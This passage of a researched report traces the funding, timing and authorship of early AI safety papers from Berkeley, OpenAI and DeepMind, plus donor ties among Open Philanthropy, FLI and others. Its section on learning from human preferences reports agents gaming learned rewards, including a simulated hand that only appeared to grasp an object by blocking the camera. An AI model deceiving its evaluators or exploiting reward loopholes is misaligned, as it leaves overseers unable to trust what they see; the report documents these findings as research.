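Russell also had about $340,000 from FLI and about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, had promised about $1.5 million over ten years, or about $150,000 a year. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell had already committed most of this money or soon would, and that he wouldn't announce a centre without much more funding.

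One possible source of funding was the NSF, where Russell had applied for an Expedition grant worth roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Competition was stiff, final proposals weren't due until January 2017, and the decision would take at least a few months more. Open Philanthropy didn't wait for the NSF's decision, because it knew of no other donor likely to give the centre substantial money soon and thought long-term support would help Russell recruit.

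Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast, as part of an experiment in checking its own judgement. It gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider the centre to have a reasonably good reputation in the field. The forecast required both conditions, which helps to explain why the odds were only even for a grant of this size. The second condition was also a weak test, since the donor's own advisers would judge it.

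The two years ended in August 2018. The grant alone could have met the spending condition only if CHAI used it up early, because spending it evenly would have left a gap of nearly $900,000 a year. The Leverhulme money would have filled only a small part of that gap. Open Philanthropy's later grants, described below, suggest that it came to think well of the centre, but they don't show what CHAI was spending in 2018, so they don't settle whether the forecast came true.

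### Which came first

The Open Philanthropy grant can only have led to work that the Berkeley authors did after receiving it or because they expected it. Many people associate the Berkeley papers with Open Philanthropy, and the second paper acknowledges the organization.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 May 2016 | Deadline for NIPS submissions |
| June 2016 | The authors post a preprint of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* |
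| 17–22 July 2016 | NIPS authors reply to their reviewers |
| 29 August 2016 | CHAI launches with Open Philanthropy's grant |
| 27 October 2016 | Deadline for the final text of NIPS papers |
| 5–8 December 2016 | Main NIPS sessions in Barcelona |
| By the end of 2016 | The authors post a preprint of *The Off-Switch Game* |
| 4 February 2017 | Workshop version of *The Off-Switch Game* |
| August 2017 | Main-track version at IJCAI in Melbourne |

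NIPS's *Call for Papers* (2016) set the submission deadline at 9 a.m. Pacific time on 20 May, earlier than the previous year. The dates for replies and final texts come from the NIPS calendar (2016), which doesn't list when authors learned whether their papers were accepted. The period for replies closed more than five weeks before the centre launched.

The June preprint already has the game, the theorems, the office supplies example and the simulation that compares the two ways of demonstrating, so the grant can't have paid for any of these. At most, the prospect of the grant could have encouraged the authors. Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting Russell with him several times over the years, and the talks about a centre became concrete earlier in 2016, after it decided to make AI risk a major priority. Russell could have had reason for optimism about the grant when his group submitted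 the paper, but he also had other money.

In the printed paper's funding statement, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank a DARPA programme called Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, CHAI and FLI. They also thank the Defense Sciences Office for a contract, and the NSF for Hadfield-Menell's fellowship. The Defense Sciences Office is part of DARPA, so the contract and the DARPA programme may be the same money. The contract number, N66001-15-2-4048, has a 15 where American defence contracts give the fiscal year, which would place the award in 2015. Berkeley Deep Drive is a university centre that studies machine learning for vehicles and has car companies among its sponsors. The paper mentions self-driving cars as one use for robots with the right objectives.

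Russell also described the group's work as "funded previously by FLI", as quoted in Conn (2016), *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, an article published on FLI's website two days after the launch. Russell sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, and FLI had an obvious interest in the credit, but he made the remark while celebrating a much larger gift from another funder, so it is decent evidence that FLI's money came earlier.

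The funding statement includes CHAI, although CHAI didn't exist when the authors submitted the paper. NIPS's *Author / Submission / Reviewer Instructions* (2016) told authors to leave acknowledgments out of submissions, so that reviewers couldn't guess who had written a paper. The June preprint has no acknowledgments either, probably because the authors posted much the same text they had submitted. They would have added the funding statement when they prepared the final version, which was due two months after CHAI opened. NIPS also let authors make minor revisions after the conference.

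Most of CHAI's money came from Open Philanthropy, so some of it may have supported the first paper without the donor being named. It could have paid for time spent on the final text or for the trip to Barcelona. It may also have paid for a little research, because the printed paper includes an experiment that the June preprint lacks. The authors varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. If it expected her to act at random, it learned nothing from her, and if it expected her to act perfectly, too many different preferences could explain the same route. The robot did best when it expected her to be good but imperfect. The authors could have run this simulation before or after the grant, and the paper would be much the same without it.

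The grant is more likely to have supported *The Off-Switch Game*. The paper acknowledges CHAI and the Open Philanthropy Project together, followed by Berkeley Deep Drive, FLI, an NSF Career Award and Hadfield-Menell's NSF fellowship. It no longer lists DARPA. The preprint appeared at most four months after the centre's launch, and the workshop and main-track versions came later, so the authors did at least some of the work while the centre had funding.

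Yet much of the argument predates the grant. The game follows the template of the first paper, and "The Off-Switch Game" takes its line that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead from an article Russell published in *Scientific American* in June 2016. The timing also limits what work the grant could have paid for. American universities usually pay their professors during the academic year, and research grants cover summer salaries, students, equipment and travel. The summer of 2016 was over by the time CHAI launched, and Hadfield-Menell had his own fellowship. Some of the money may have paid for travel to Melbourne, computing, work on the final version or a lighter teaching load for the professors. No published source gives an amount for any of these.

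Neither paper acknowledges the Leverhulme Trust, although its pledge was the largest of Russell's other sources of money. Both Open Philanthropy and TerraSwarm connect the Trust with his work.

Later accounts have blurred the order of events. Conn gave *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as an example of the research the new centre would do and said it was published that month, but the preprint was more than two months old. She may have meant its acceptance by NIPS. Wikipedia's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* describes the centre's approach mainly in terms of inverse reinforcement learning and mentions its work on robots that can override an off switch. This is a fair description of what CHAI went on to study. But Russell had been working on inverse reinforcement learning for 18 years before Open Philanthropy funded the centre, and a reader would naturally assume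 that the centre and its funding came first.

The dates suggest instead that Open Philanthropy found a group already doing the research it wanted, and paid for that work to continue and grow. It listed inverse reinforcement learning first among the topics the centre might study. The June preprint may have helped Russell's case, though Open Philanthropy doesn't mention it among its reasons for the grant.

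### CHAI's later funding

If the grant mattered, it was mostly to work that came after these two papers. CHAI received another $200,000 from Open Philanthropy, over two years, for research by graduate students and postdocs. Wikipedia dates this grant to 2019. Open Philanthropy also gave $705,000 over two years to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit outside the university, for its work with CHAI. That grant paid for one year of work by machine learning researchers the non-profit had hired and two years of support for the centre. It wouldn't show up in a search for grants to UC Berkeley.

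The 2021 renewal was more than twice the size of the first grant. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna pay for many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists it as $11,955,246 over five years in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). That is about $2.4 million a year, so this donor's money alone would have passed the spending level in the 2016 forecast, three years after the forecast's date.

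Good Ventures updated the renewal amount in April 2024, apparently upward. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* gives CHAI's total from Open Philanthropy as just over $17.1 million in June 2022. The launch grant, the 2019 grant and the renewal's current amount add up to about $17.7 million. If the entry counted the same three grants, the original renewal was probably some $600,000 smaller.

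Open Philanthropy gave about 95% of the CHAI funding that EA Forum lists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on long-term risks, gave nearly $780,000, and Effective Altruism Funds, which pools donations from many people, gave over $120,000. The list leaves out government grants and Leverhulme's money, so we can't use it to calculate Open Philanthropy's share of CHAI's whole budget.

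CHAI still had a website and a Berkeley address in 2026. The newest progress report in the website's menu covers the year to May 2023, which suggests infrequent updates more than inactivity. The five-year grant renewal from 2021 ends in 2026.

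## OpenAI and DeepMind on learning from human preferences

The Berkeley authors had worked out in theory how a robot might learn what a person wants. In June 2017, six researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which presents a practical method for part of that problem. The method relied on people's choices between short video clips. A longer version of the paper, posted online, describes this as a special case of the Berkeley game in which the human can only state preferences.

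OpenAI and DeepMind were rivals. They hired from the same small pool of researchers, and both wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. The authors' accounts of why they worked together are short, and each is incomplete.

### Six authors from two laboratories

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* lists its authors in the conference proceedings as Christiano, Leike, Brown, Martic, Legg and Amodei. Christiano and Amodei, both of OpenAI, have the first and last places, which in machine learning usually go to the main contributor and the senior author. The proceedings list Brown under Google Brain, but he did his work on the paper at OpenAI, so OpenAI and DeepMind each supplied three people. The version that the authors posted in 2023 gives a private email address for Brown and no employer.

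A month after the paper came out, Amodei discussed the collaboration in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. When Wiblin asked how AI organisations could avoid an arms race in which they neglected safety, Amodei said the collaboration was partly meant to get the two organisations working together. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and he thought conflict was less likely when people at the big laboratories were friends. He was less sure this would still work once there were many more laboratories. He didn't mention who had proposed the paper, or when.

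OpenAI had about 55 staff at the time. Its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, who both worked on this paper, and a third person was due to start within weeks. Amodei and Christiano had already written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with four other people, and the new paper addressed two problems from it. One is reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way nobody intended. The other is how to supervise an agent that takes far more actions than a person has time to check.

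Amodei also wanted to persuade his own colleagues. Many people at OpenAI cared about safety in the long run but doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet. According to Amodei, the paper convinced some of them, while others told him it was ordinary machine learning and they couldn't see the connection to AGI.

Leike, who was at DeepMind, already had links to most of the other institutions discussed here. He was still a research associate at FHI, and MIRI (2017) announced in its February newsletter that he had become one of its research advisors. According to the same newsletter, a panel on technical safety at an FLI conference in Asilomar, California, included people from both DeepMind and OpenAI. Leike had also written a 2016 workshop paper with Owain Evans of FHI and two others about an agent that must give up some reward to see its rewards, a problem close to that of expensive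 human feedback. Evans, Laurent Orseau and Victoria Krakovna read a draft of the preferences paper.

The two laboratories announced the paper a day apart. On 12 June, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, presented it on DeepMind's website as the "first results from our collaboration" and called the collaboration ongoing. They named all six authors, with Brown under OpenAI. They also cited the Partnership on AI, an industry body DeepMind had co-founded, as another sign that the company took its responsibilities seriously. Amodei also sat on the Partnership's board, according to his biography in Microsoft Research's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei*.

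Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray wrote OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, dated 13 June 2017. Ray isn't an author of the paper. They credited DeepMind's safety team and named Leike, Martic and Legg, but not Brown. They also said the two organisations planned to keep collaborating on long-term safety, and invited readers to apply for jobs at OpenAI. Neither announcement describes an agreement, a shared budget or a division of the work.

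Leike's account suggests that there was little more to the collaboration at the time. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that the laboratories had "just started" to collaborate on technical safety and were doing follow-up work. He hoped they would find more projects and work more closely. The interview came out in March 2018, but he calls the paper recent, so they probably recorded it some months earlier.

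Axios' *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse* (2017), a summary of a Wired article, attributed the collaboration to Google, DeepMind's owner, and Elon Musk, OpenAI's best-known donor. The authors' accounts of how the work came about mention neither Musk nor Google's managers.

The authors don't say who did what, but Brown probably ran the part of the experiment in which people judged clips. The judges were told to message "@tom" if the server stopped sending clips for more than a couple of minutes. One unnamed author judged the clips for two of the robot tasks because time was short. The Atari agents used a learning algorithm from DeepMind, and the robots ran in OpenAI's Gym, a free collection of test environments.

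### From clips to rewards

A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward to maximize. In Go the reward is easy to specify, because a short program can check who won. Amodei's example of a hard case is a personal assistant that should make someone's life easier without passing her private information to her boss. A short reward formula would miss most of what she cares about, and a long one would probably contain mistakes.

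Amodei, Christiano and Ray report that it took two hours to write a reward formula that made a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. A person taught the robot a more elegant backflip in under an hour by choosing between video clips of its movements.

The method uses two neural networks. One controls the agent. The other, called the reward predictor, estimates how much a person would like what the agent is doing. The agent begins by acting mostly at random. The system shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and she picks the one she prefers or calls a tie. If she answers that she can't tell, the system discards the pair. The predictor learns from her answers, and the agent learns to maximize the predicted reward. These steps run at the same time, so she is usually judging what the agent has recently learned to do.

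To learn from a choice, the predictor has to turn its estimates into a forecast of that choice. It adds up the predicted rewards over each clip, which gives totals R₁ and R₂, and then calculates

P(she prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

In Pong, for example, the predictor might give a total reward of 2 to a clip in which the agent wins a point and 1 to a clip in which it loses one. The formula then gives a 73% chance that the human evaluator prefers the winning clip. Equal totals would give 50%.

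Training adjusts the predictor to fit her choices. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the clip she chose. It is 0.31 if she picks the winning point and 1.31 if she picks the losing one. Reducing the total penalty over thousands of comparisons raises the predicted reward for whatever the preferred clips have in common. The formula for the probabilities dates from 1952 and resembles the rating system for chess players, in which the gap between two ratings gives the odds of a win.

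People also press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that she answers at random. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and means that no forecast goes above 95%. They also train three predictors and mostly show her the pairs the predictors disagree on. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random, though it seems a sensible way to save her time.

People have to keep judging the agent's behavior throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and rallied endlessly. Leike explained to Wiblin and Harris that the agent ends up in situations the predictor was not trained on, where the predictor still gives confident estimates.

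An agent can also fool the person evaluating it. Amodei, Christiano and Ray describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. They fixed this by adding thick white lines that helped people judge depth.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons each did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, they usually did worse, though often not by much. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the game's own score, because the judges gave the agent credit for getting closer to the car in front, not just for passing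 it.

In announcing these results, OpenAI mentioned "strong and sometimes superhuman performance", while DeepMind said that the method failed completely on Q\*bert and Breakout. DeepMind's announcement was more modest, perhaps too modest about Breakout, since the paper reports substantial improvement there with simulated judges.

DeepMind claimed in its announcement that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough, including for new behaviours such as the backflip. But the authors judged the clips for the new behaviours themselves, so the backflip doesn't show that somebody with no technical training could have taught it. The ordinary robot tasks do show that contractors could teach an agent.

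### What the experiments cost

The authors gave contractors a sentence or two about each task and asked them to compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Those judging an Atari game had to play it for five minutes first. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, and each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
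| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Human time per task, at 3–5 seconds each | 35–58 minutes | 4.6–7.6 hours |
| Training runs with human judges, per task | 1 | 1 |
| Runs averaged for each other result | 5 | 3 |

The Atari judges must have worked at the fast end of that range to finish within five hours. The human feedback for the headline results, as listed in the table, adds up to about 44,000 comparisons, or between 37 and 61 hours of work. At the US minimum wage, which the authors used for their own estimate, that would cost only $270 to $440, though they may well have paid more.

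In most of the training runs, a program that knew the true score replaced the human judge. It picked the better clip instantly, so the authors could repeat the experiment many times, vary the number of comparisons and remove parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Their reported Atari results imply roughly 200 runs, if they tested every variation on all seven games. At their estimate of about $25 a run, these would cost around $5,000. This excludes failed and unreported runs, which are usually common in this kind of research.

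As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose each of the six authors spent four months on the project and cost an employer $200,000 a year. Their time would cost $400,000, eighty times the estimated price of renting the computers.

### What a university group could have done

A university group could have paid for the human judges and done the robot experiments. The reward predictor for the robots was a small network with two layers of 64 units. TRPO, the algorithm that trained the robots, was by John Schulman and four co-authors, including Pieter Abbeel of the Berkeley group. A university group could also have afforded $5,000 for the Atari runs, but 200 one-day runs would take most of a year on one machine. They take five days on forty machines, and researchers who get results that quickly can try many more ideas before a conference deadline.

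The general idea was already in the academic literature. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli had published a method for learning from comparisons of short clips at NIPS in 2012, but they tested it only with simulated human choices. Riad Akrour and colleagues had developed a method that learned from comparisons of whole runs, on tasks where the robot could move in only four ways. Christiano and colleagues describe their main contribution as making the approach work with deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks learn from a great deal of experience. In their experiments, an Atari agent played the equivalent of about 900 hours, of which a person saw about five.

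Well-funded laboratories had the advantage in doing this at scale, mostly because of the people they employed. Deep reinforcement learning was unreliable and required skills that few people had. Amodei told Wiblin that industrial laboratories, in which he included OpenAI, had more computing power than universities and were "winning the talent war". He admitted to some bias. He also thought that a 17-year-old with a $1,000 graphics processor could start learning the field at home, and he named Abbeel and others doing strong work at universities.

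Academics published related work soon afterwards. In 2017, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin and three co-authors took an older method, in which a person rates an agent as it acts, and adapted it to deep networks. In 2018, Evans and three co-authors published a paper in which a person blocks an agent's dangerous actions while it learns. So research on the subject didn't require a company's budget. A university group could probably have published a smaller version of the preferences paper, with the robot tasks and perhaps two or three games, though it would have needed someone very good at training these agents.

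### A paper without a grant

The authors name no outside funder, and the award field in the NIPS website's record for the paper is empty.

Researchers on a company payroll usually have no grant to acknowledge. DeepMind files annual accounts in Britain, and OpenAI, as a non-profit, filed tax returns in the United States, but these give totals for the whole organisation. Outsiders could not use them to work out the cost of one paper, and the laboratories may never have calculated it.

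OpenAI's budget also came from donors, whose names don't appear in the paper. Amodei told Wiblin that the main ones were Musk, Sam Altman and Dustin Moskovitz. A search of funding statements for Moskovitz's philanthropy will therefore find *The Off-Switch Game*, which thanks the Open Philanthropy Project, but miss this paper, which his money partly supported through OpenAI's general budget.

### The 2018 sequel

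*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), the follow-up that Leike had mentioned, appeared at NIPS 2018 in Montreal. It addressed a weakness of learning from comparisons alone. In some games, an agent that starts by acting at random almost never does anything worth preferring, so a person's comparisons teach it very little. Ibarz and colleagues first had the agent imitate recordings of an expert game tester, then improved it with comparisons as before.

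They used nine Atari games and up to 6,800 comparisons per run. The combined method beat pure imitation in seven games and played better than people in two. Demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. As in 2017, a program made most of the comparisons. Comparisons by human contractors worked about as well in most games but clearly worse in three. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the agent got stuck repeating that behaviour.

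Ibarz and colleagues also showed why the person has to stay involved. They took reward predictors from successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games, the new agents exploited loopholes in the predictors, and their predicted rewards rose sharply while their real scores collapsed.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* needed even more computing. Its main comparison tested three versions of the method with four amounts of feedback on nine games, with three runs of each, for a total of 324 runs. The submitted draft claimed that Atari games were simple enough for many experiments, which a reviewer thought questionable "unless you're a large industrial research lab". The claim is missing from the published text, so the authors seem to have accepted the point.

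By then more authors were at DeepMind (Borja Ibarz, Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Legg) than at OpenAI (Geoffrey Irving and Amodei). DeepMind researchers had also used the expert recordings before. Christiano, Brown and Martic weren't authors, though Martic is thanked for his comments. The acknowledgments, like those of 2017, don't mention a grant.

The two safety teams also set out separate plans that autumn. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Martic, Legg and three others, none of them from OpenAI, proposed building on learned rewards. Christiano and Amodei published a different approach with Buck Shlegeris, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and gets help from copies of the system she is training. The two teams don't seem to have written another paper together.

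### Where the authors went

Three of the six authors later worked at the AI company Anthropic. Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five others, including Brown. Brown had returned to OpenAI from Google and was first author of its 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Dario Amodei listed the preferences paper among the projects that members of the founding group had worked on.

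Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and came to lead its alignment work. He resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that the company had put new products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic the same month. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In 2024 the US government made him head of safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Legg stayed at DeepMind and became its chief AGI scientist. Martic was still there in late 2018, but much less is publicly known about his career since then.

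Several of them applied the method to language models. Christiano and Amodei helped write a 2020 OpenAI paper on training a model to write summaries by asking people which of two summaries they preferred. Christiano and Leike helped write OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, and OpenAI used much the same technique for ChatGPT later that year. By then the technique was widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

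Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind still sometimes publish safety work together, usually in larger groups. In July 2025, about forty researchers from both laboratories, Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It argued that developers should try to preserve the ability to read an AI system's reasoning as it works through a problem. Legg was the only author of the 2017 preferences paper who signed it. The others who signed included Krakovna, Evans, Irving and Anca Dragan of the Berkeley group, who had moved to DeepMind. That October, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had defeated most of the published defences they tested, which were meant to stop attackers from making language models misbehave.

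## The donors behind several of the institutions

Google paid DeepMind's researchers. The other institutions behind the four papers depended partly on gifts, many of them from the same few people. Elon Musk gave money to OpenAI and to FLI's grants programme. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave through Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, co-founded both FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. According to Fortune (2020), he was also a prominent donor to FHI and gave money to MIRI.

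Fortune describes both Musk and Tallinn as early backers of OpenAI, though OpenAI's December 2015 launch announcement names Musk among its donors and doesn't mention Tallinn. Both men had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, but that was two years before *Safely Interruptible Agents*, so those investments don't make them funders of the paper.

### FLI's 2015 competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Tallinn paid for all of it, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Later that month Musk promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him as saying he was responding to the leading AI researchers who had signed FLI's open letter on the subject. DeepMind's founders were among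 the signatories.

FLI set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for a first round, and his terms required it to spend $2 million in each of three years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after seeing the applications, because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Musk therefore supplied about 83% of the money and Open Philanthropy about 17%.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put the round's total at $7.1 million in its annual report, about $7 million in its announcement, and $6.5 million in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The 37 awards listed in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million. FLI doesn't explain the differences, which may come from running costs or from projects that received less than the panel recommended.

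Applicants to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words (up to 1,000 for a proposed centre), a rough budget and a CV. FLI's panel invited the best applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages, which outside experts reviewed and the panel ranked in late June. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) gave priority to research that would help keep AI beneficial even if it greatly exceeded its current abilities. Within that focus, reviewers were to consider a project's expected benefit per dollar, including its scientific rigour and its effect on the researchers' careers. Only universities and other non-profits could apply, which ruled out DeepMind, and OpenAI had not yet been founded.

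Nearly 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million, and about one in eight received a grant. The amount requested may overstate demand, since a short summary takes little effort to write. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than FLI's polling of the reviewers had led it to expect.

FLI also told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Ten of the 32 project grants were below that amount, although the call had described project grants as roughly $100,000 to $500,000. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets helped drive away some strong applicants from leading institutions, and that this was partly why the winners included little work on deep learning.

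Open Philanthropy's interest in the round also gave it a say in who won. According to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), its adviser Dario Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second stage. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believed the ten would probably have failed at the first stage without him. It avoided naming individual projects, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the four belonged to anyone discussed here.

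### What Berkeley, FHI and MIRI received

The amounts below are the recommended awards in FLI's annual report.

| Institution | Lead researcher | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning | $342,727 |
| UC Berkeley | Paul Christiano | Counterfactual Human Oversight | $50,000 |
| FHI, with Cambridge | Nick Bostrom | Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence | $1,500,000 |
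| FHI | Owain Evans | Inferring Human Values | $227,212 |
| FHI | Owen Cotton-Barratt | Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety | $119,670 |
| MIRI | Benya Fallenstein | Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests | $250,000 |
| MIRI | Katja Grace | AI Impacts | $49,310 |

FLI lists Cotton-Barratt under the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, but the Oxford Martin School, in *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, counts his grant as FHI's.

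These seven awards come to about $2.5 million, or 38% of the total. Most of that went to Bostrom's centre in one large grant. Excluding that grant, the three institutions received about a fifth of the money, and the rest went to teams at places such as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard. Russell's award was the largest project grant of the round.

The centre grant, which went jointly to FHI and CSER, looks the most like insiders funding insiders. Tallinn had co-founded both CSER and FLI, and when Musk announced his gift, CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers. In its call, FLI promised confidential review by recognised experts but didn't explain how the panel would handle such ties. The proposal may still have been the best one, since FLI had asked for a centre on long-term AI policy and few groups in 2015 could have set one up.

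Small sums also moved between the institutes. Grace (2015) reports in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her project, which studies when and how AI might reach human abilities, received $8,700 from FHI to support it until its FLI grant began.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) lists 1 September 2015 as the payment date and August 2018 as the end of multi-year grants. If Russell's grant ran for the full term, it was active while both Berkeley papers were being written, which is consistent with their acknowledgments of FLI. Formally, FLI recommended the grants and a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid them. Musk was probably the main source of the FLI money behind the two papers, although neither names him.

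### Open Philanthropy's own grants

Open Philanthropy soon became a much larger funder than FLI. Besides the launch grant to CHAI in 2016, it made these grants to institutions connected with the four papers:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI | $1,186,000 | More projects in the 2015 competition |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | General support |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 over three years | General support and a partnership |
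| March 2017 | FHI | $1,995,425 | General support, mainly reserves and new staff |
| May 2017 | FLI | $100,000 | General support, mainly for another request for technical proposals |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years | General support |
| October 2017 | UC Berkeley | $1,450,016 | A four-year project led by Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan |

Open Philanthropy also gave FLI an earlier grant for general support. FLI planned to spend about $20,000 on travel, including sending researchers to several major machine learning conferences. This is the most direct evidence that a donor wanted safety researchers at these conferences, though travel funding doesn't affect whether a paper is accepted.

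The grants in the table total about $39 million, and OpenAI received 77% of it. OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research, and Open Philanthropy (2017) proposed something larger. Under the proposal, Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to encourage work on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

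Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It regarded OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best combined leading AI research with an explicit aim of building transformative AI, and it wanted to be close to at least one of them. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risks. It admitted that explaining its full reasoning for a grant of this size would be "prohibitively difficult".

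The grant began about three months before the preferences paper came out. At $10 million a year, it would have provided roughly $2.5 million by then, for an organisation of about 55 people. It probably paid a small part of the cost of finishing the paper, but the researchers must have designed the method and run many of the experiments earlier.

Open Philanthropy was much less sure about MIRI. It made the 2016 grant despite strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda and difficulty judging the technical quality of the work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, a very positive review from a respected machine learning researcher helped change its mind. It still doubted the value of the research, but decided to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget because the work differed so much from other safety research and might be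 extremely valuable.

### FHI's other funders

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a wider mix of funders than MIRI. The Oxford Martin School made FHI one of its first research programmes and paid for its work on the future impacts of technology. The insurer Amlin, Alexander Tamas and other private donors also contributed. The European Research Council gave Bostrom a grant in 2015 to work on decisions about catastrophic risks. In 2017 FHI wrote that much of its funding came from large block academic grants. These grants were tied to particular projects, so it welcomed Open Philanthropy's money, which it could use more freely to hire people.

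Open Philanthropy's general support for FHI arrived about nine months after *Safely Interruptible Agents* appeared at UAI. Its total for FHI also included an earlier grant to hire Piers Millett, who worked on biosecurity (Open Philanthropy, 2017). None of this money can have paid for the paper. A small part of Open Philanthropy's money could have reached FHI before then through FLI, but the FLI awards were for other projects.

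Fortune lists Musk among FHI's funders, but this may refer only to the FLI centre grant. The University of Oxford's 2015 article about that grant is titled *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, although the grant came from FLI and included money from Open Philanthropy.

FHI later relied much more heavily on Open Philanthropy, which gave it $12,250,810 for work on global catastrophic risks, about six times the 2017 grant, as well as several smaller sums.

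### The ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed

At the end of its account of the $30 million grant it had just promised OpenAI, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei and Christiano were two of the preferences paper's six authors.

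Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, Christiano and three others, was another of Open Philanthropy's advisers. In its 2015 grant round, FLI gave him $88,050 for a summer programme, and Open Philanthropy says the round also supported a workshop he ran at a machine learning conference in 2016. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the round, later managed Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, including the 2017 grant to Levine and Dragan.

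Few of these ties would be visible on Open Philanthropy's website today. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it generally stopped publishing disclosures of such ties in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones, leaving a few that people had already discussed publicly or that helped to explain a grant. Its staff must still report relationships internally before it approves a grant. Open Philanthropy said the change was meant to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, and argued that it would miss some of its best opportunities if it avoided everyone its staff knew. That may be true, but a grant page without a disclosure is not evidence that the people involved didn't know each other.

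### Shared money, staff and problems

The four papers differ in whether they show a shared donor, shared staff or a shared research problem. Two institutions can have the same donor without employing any of the same people, and researchers who have never met can work on the same problem.

| Paper | Same donor | Same staff | Same research problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safely Interruptible Agents* | FLI funded both FHI and MIRI, but not DeepMind | Armstrong, at FHI and MIRI | MIRI's work on corrigibility |
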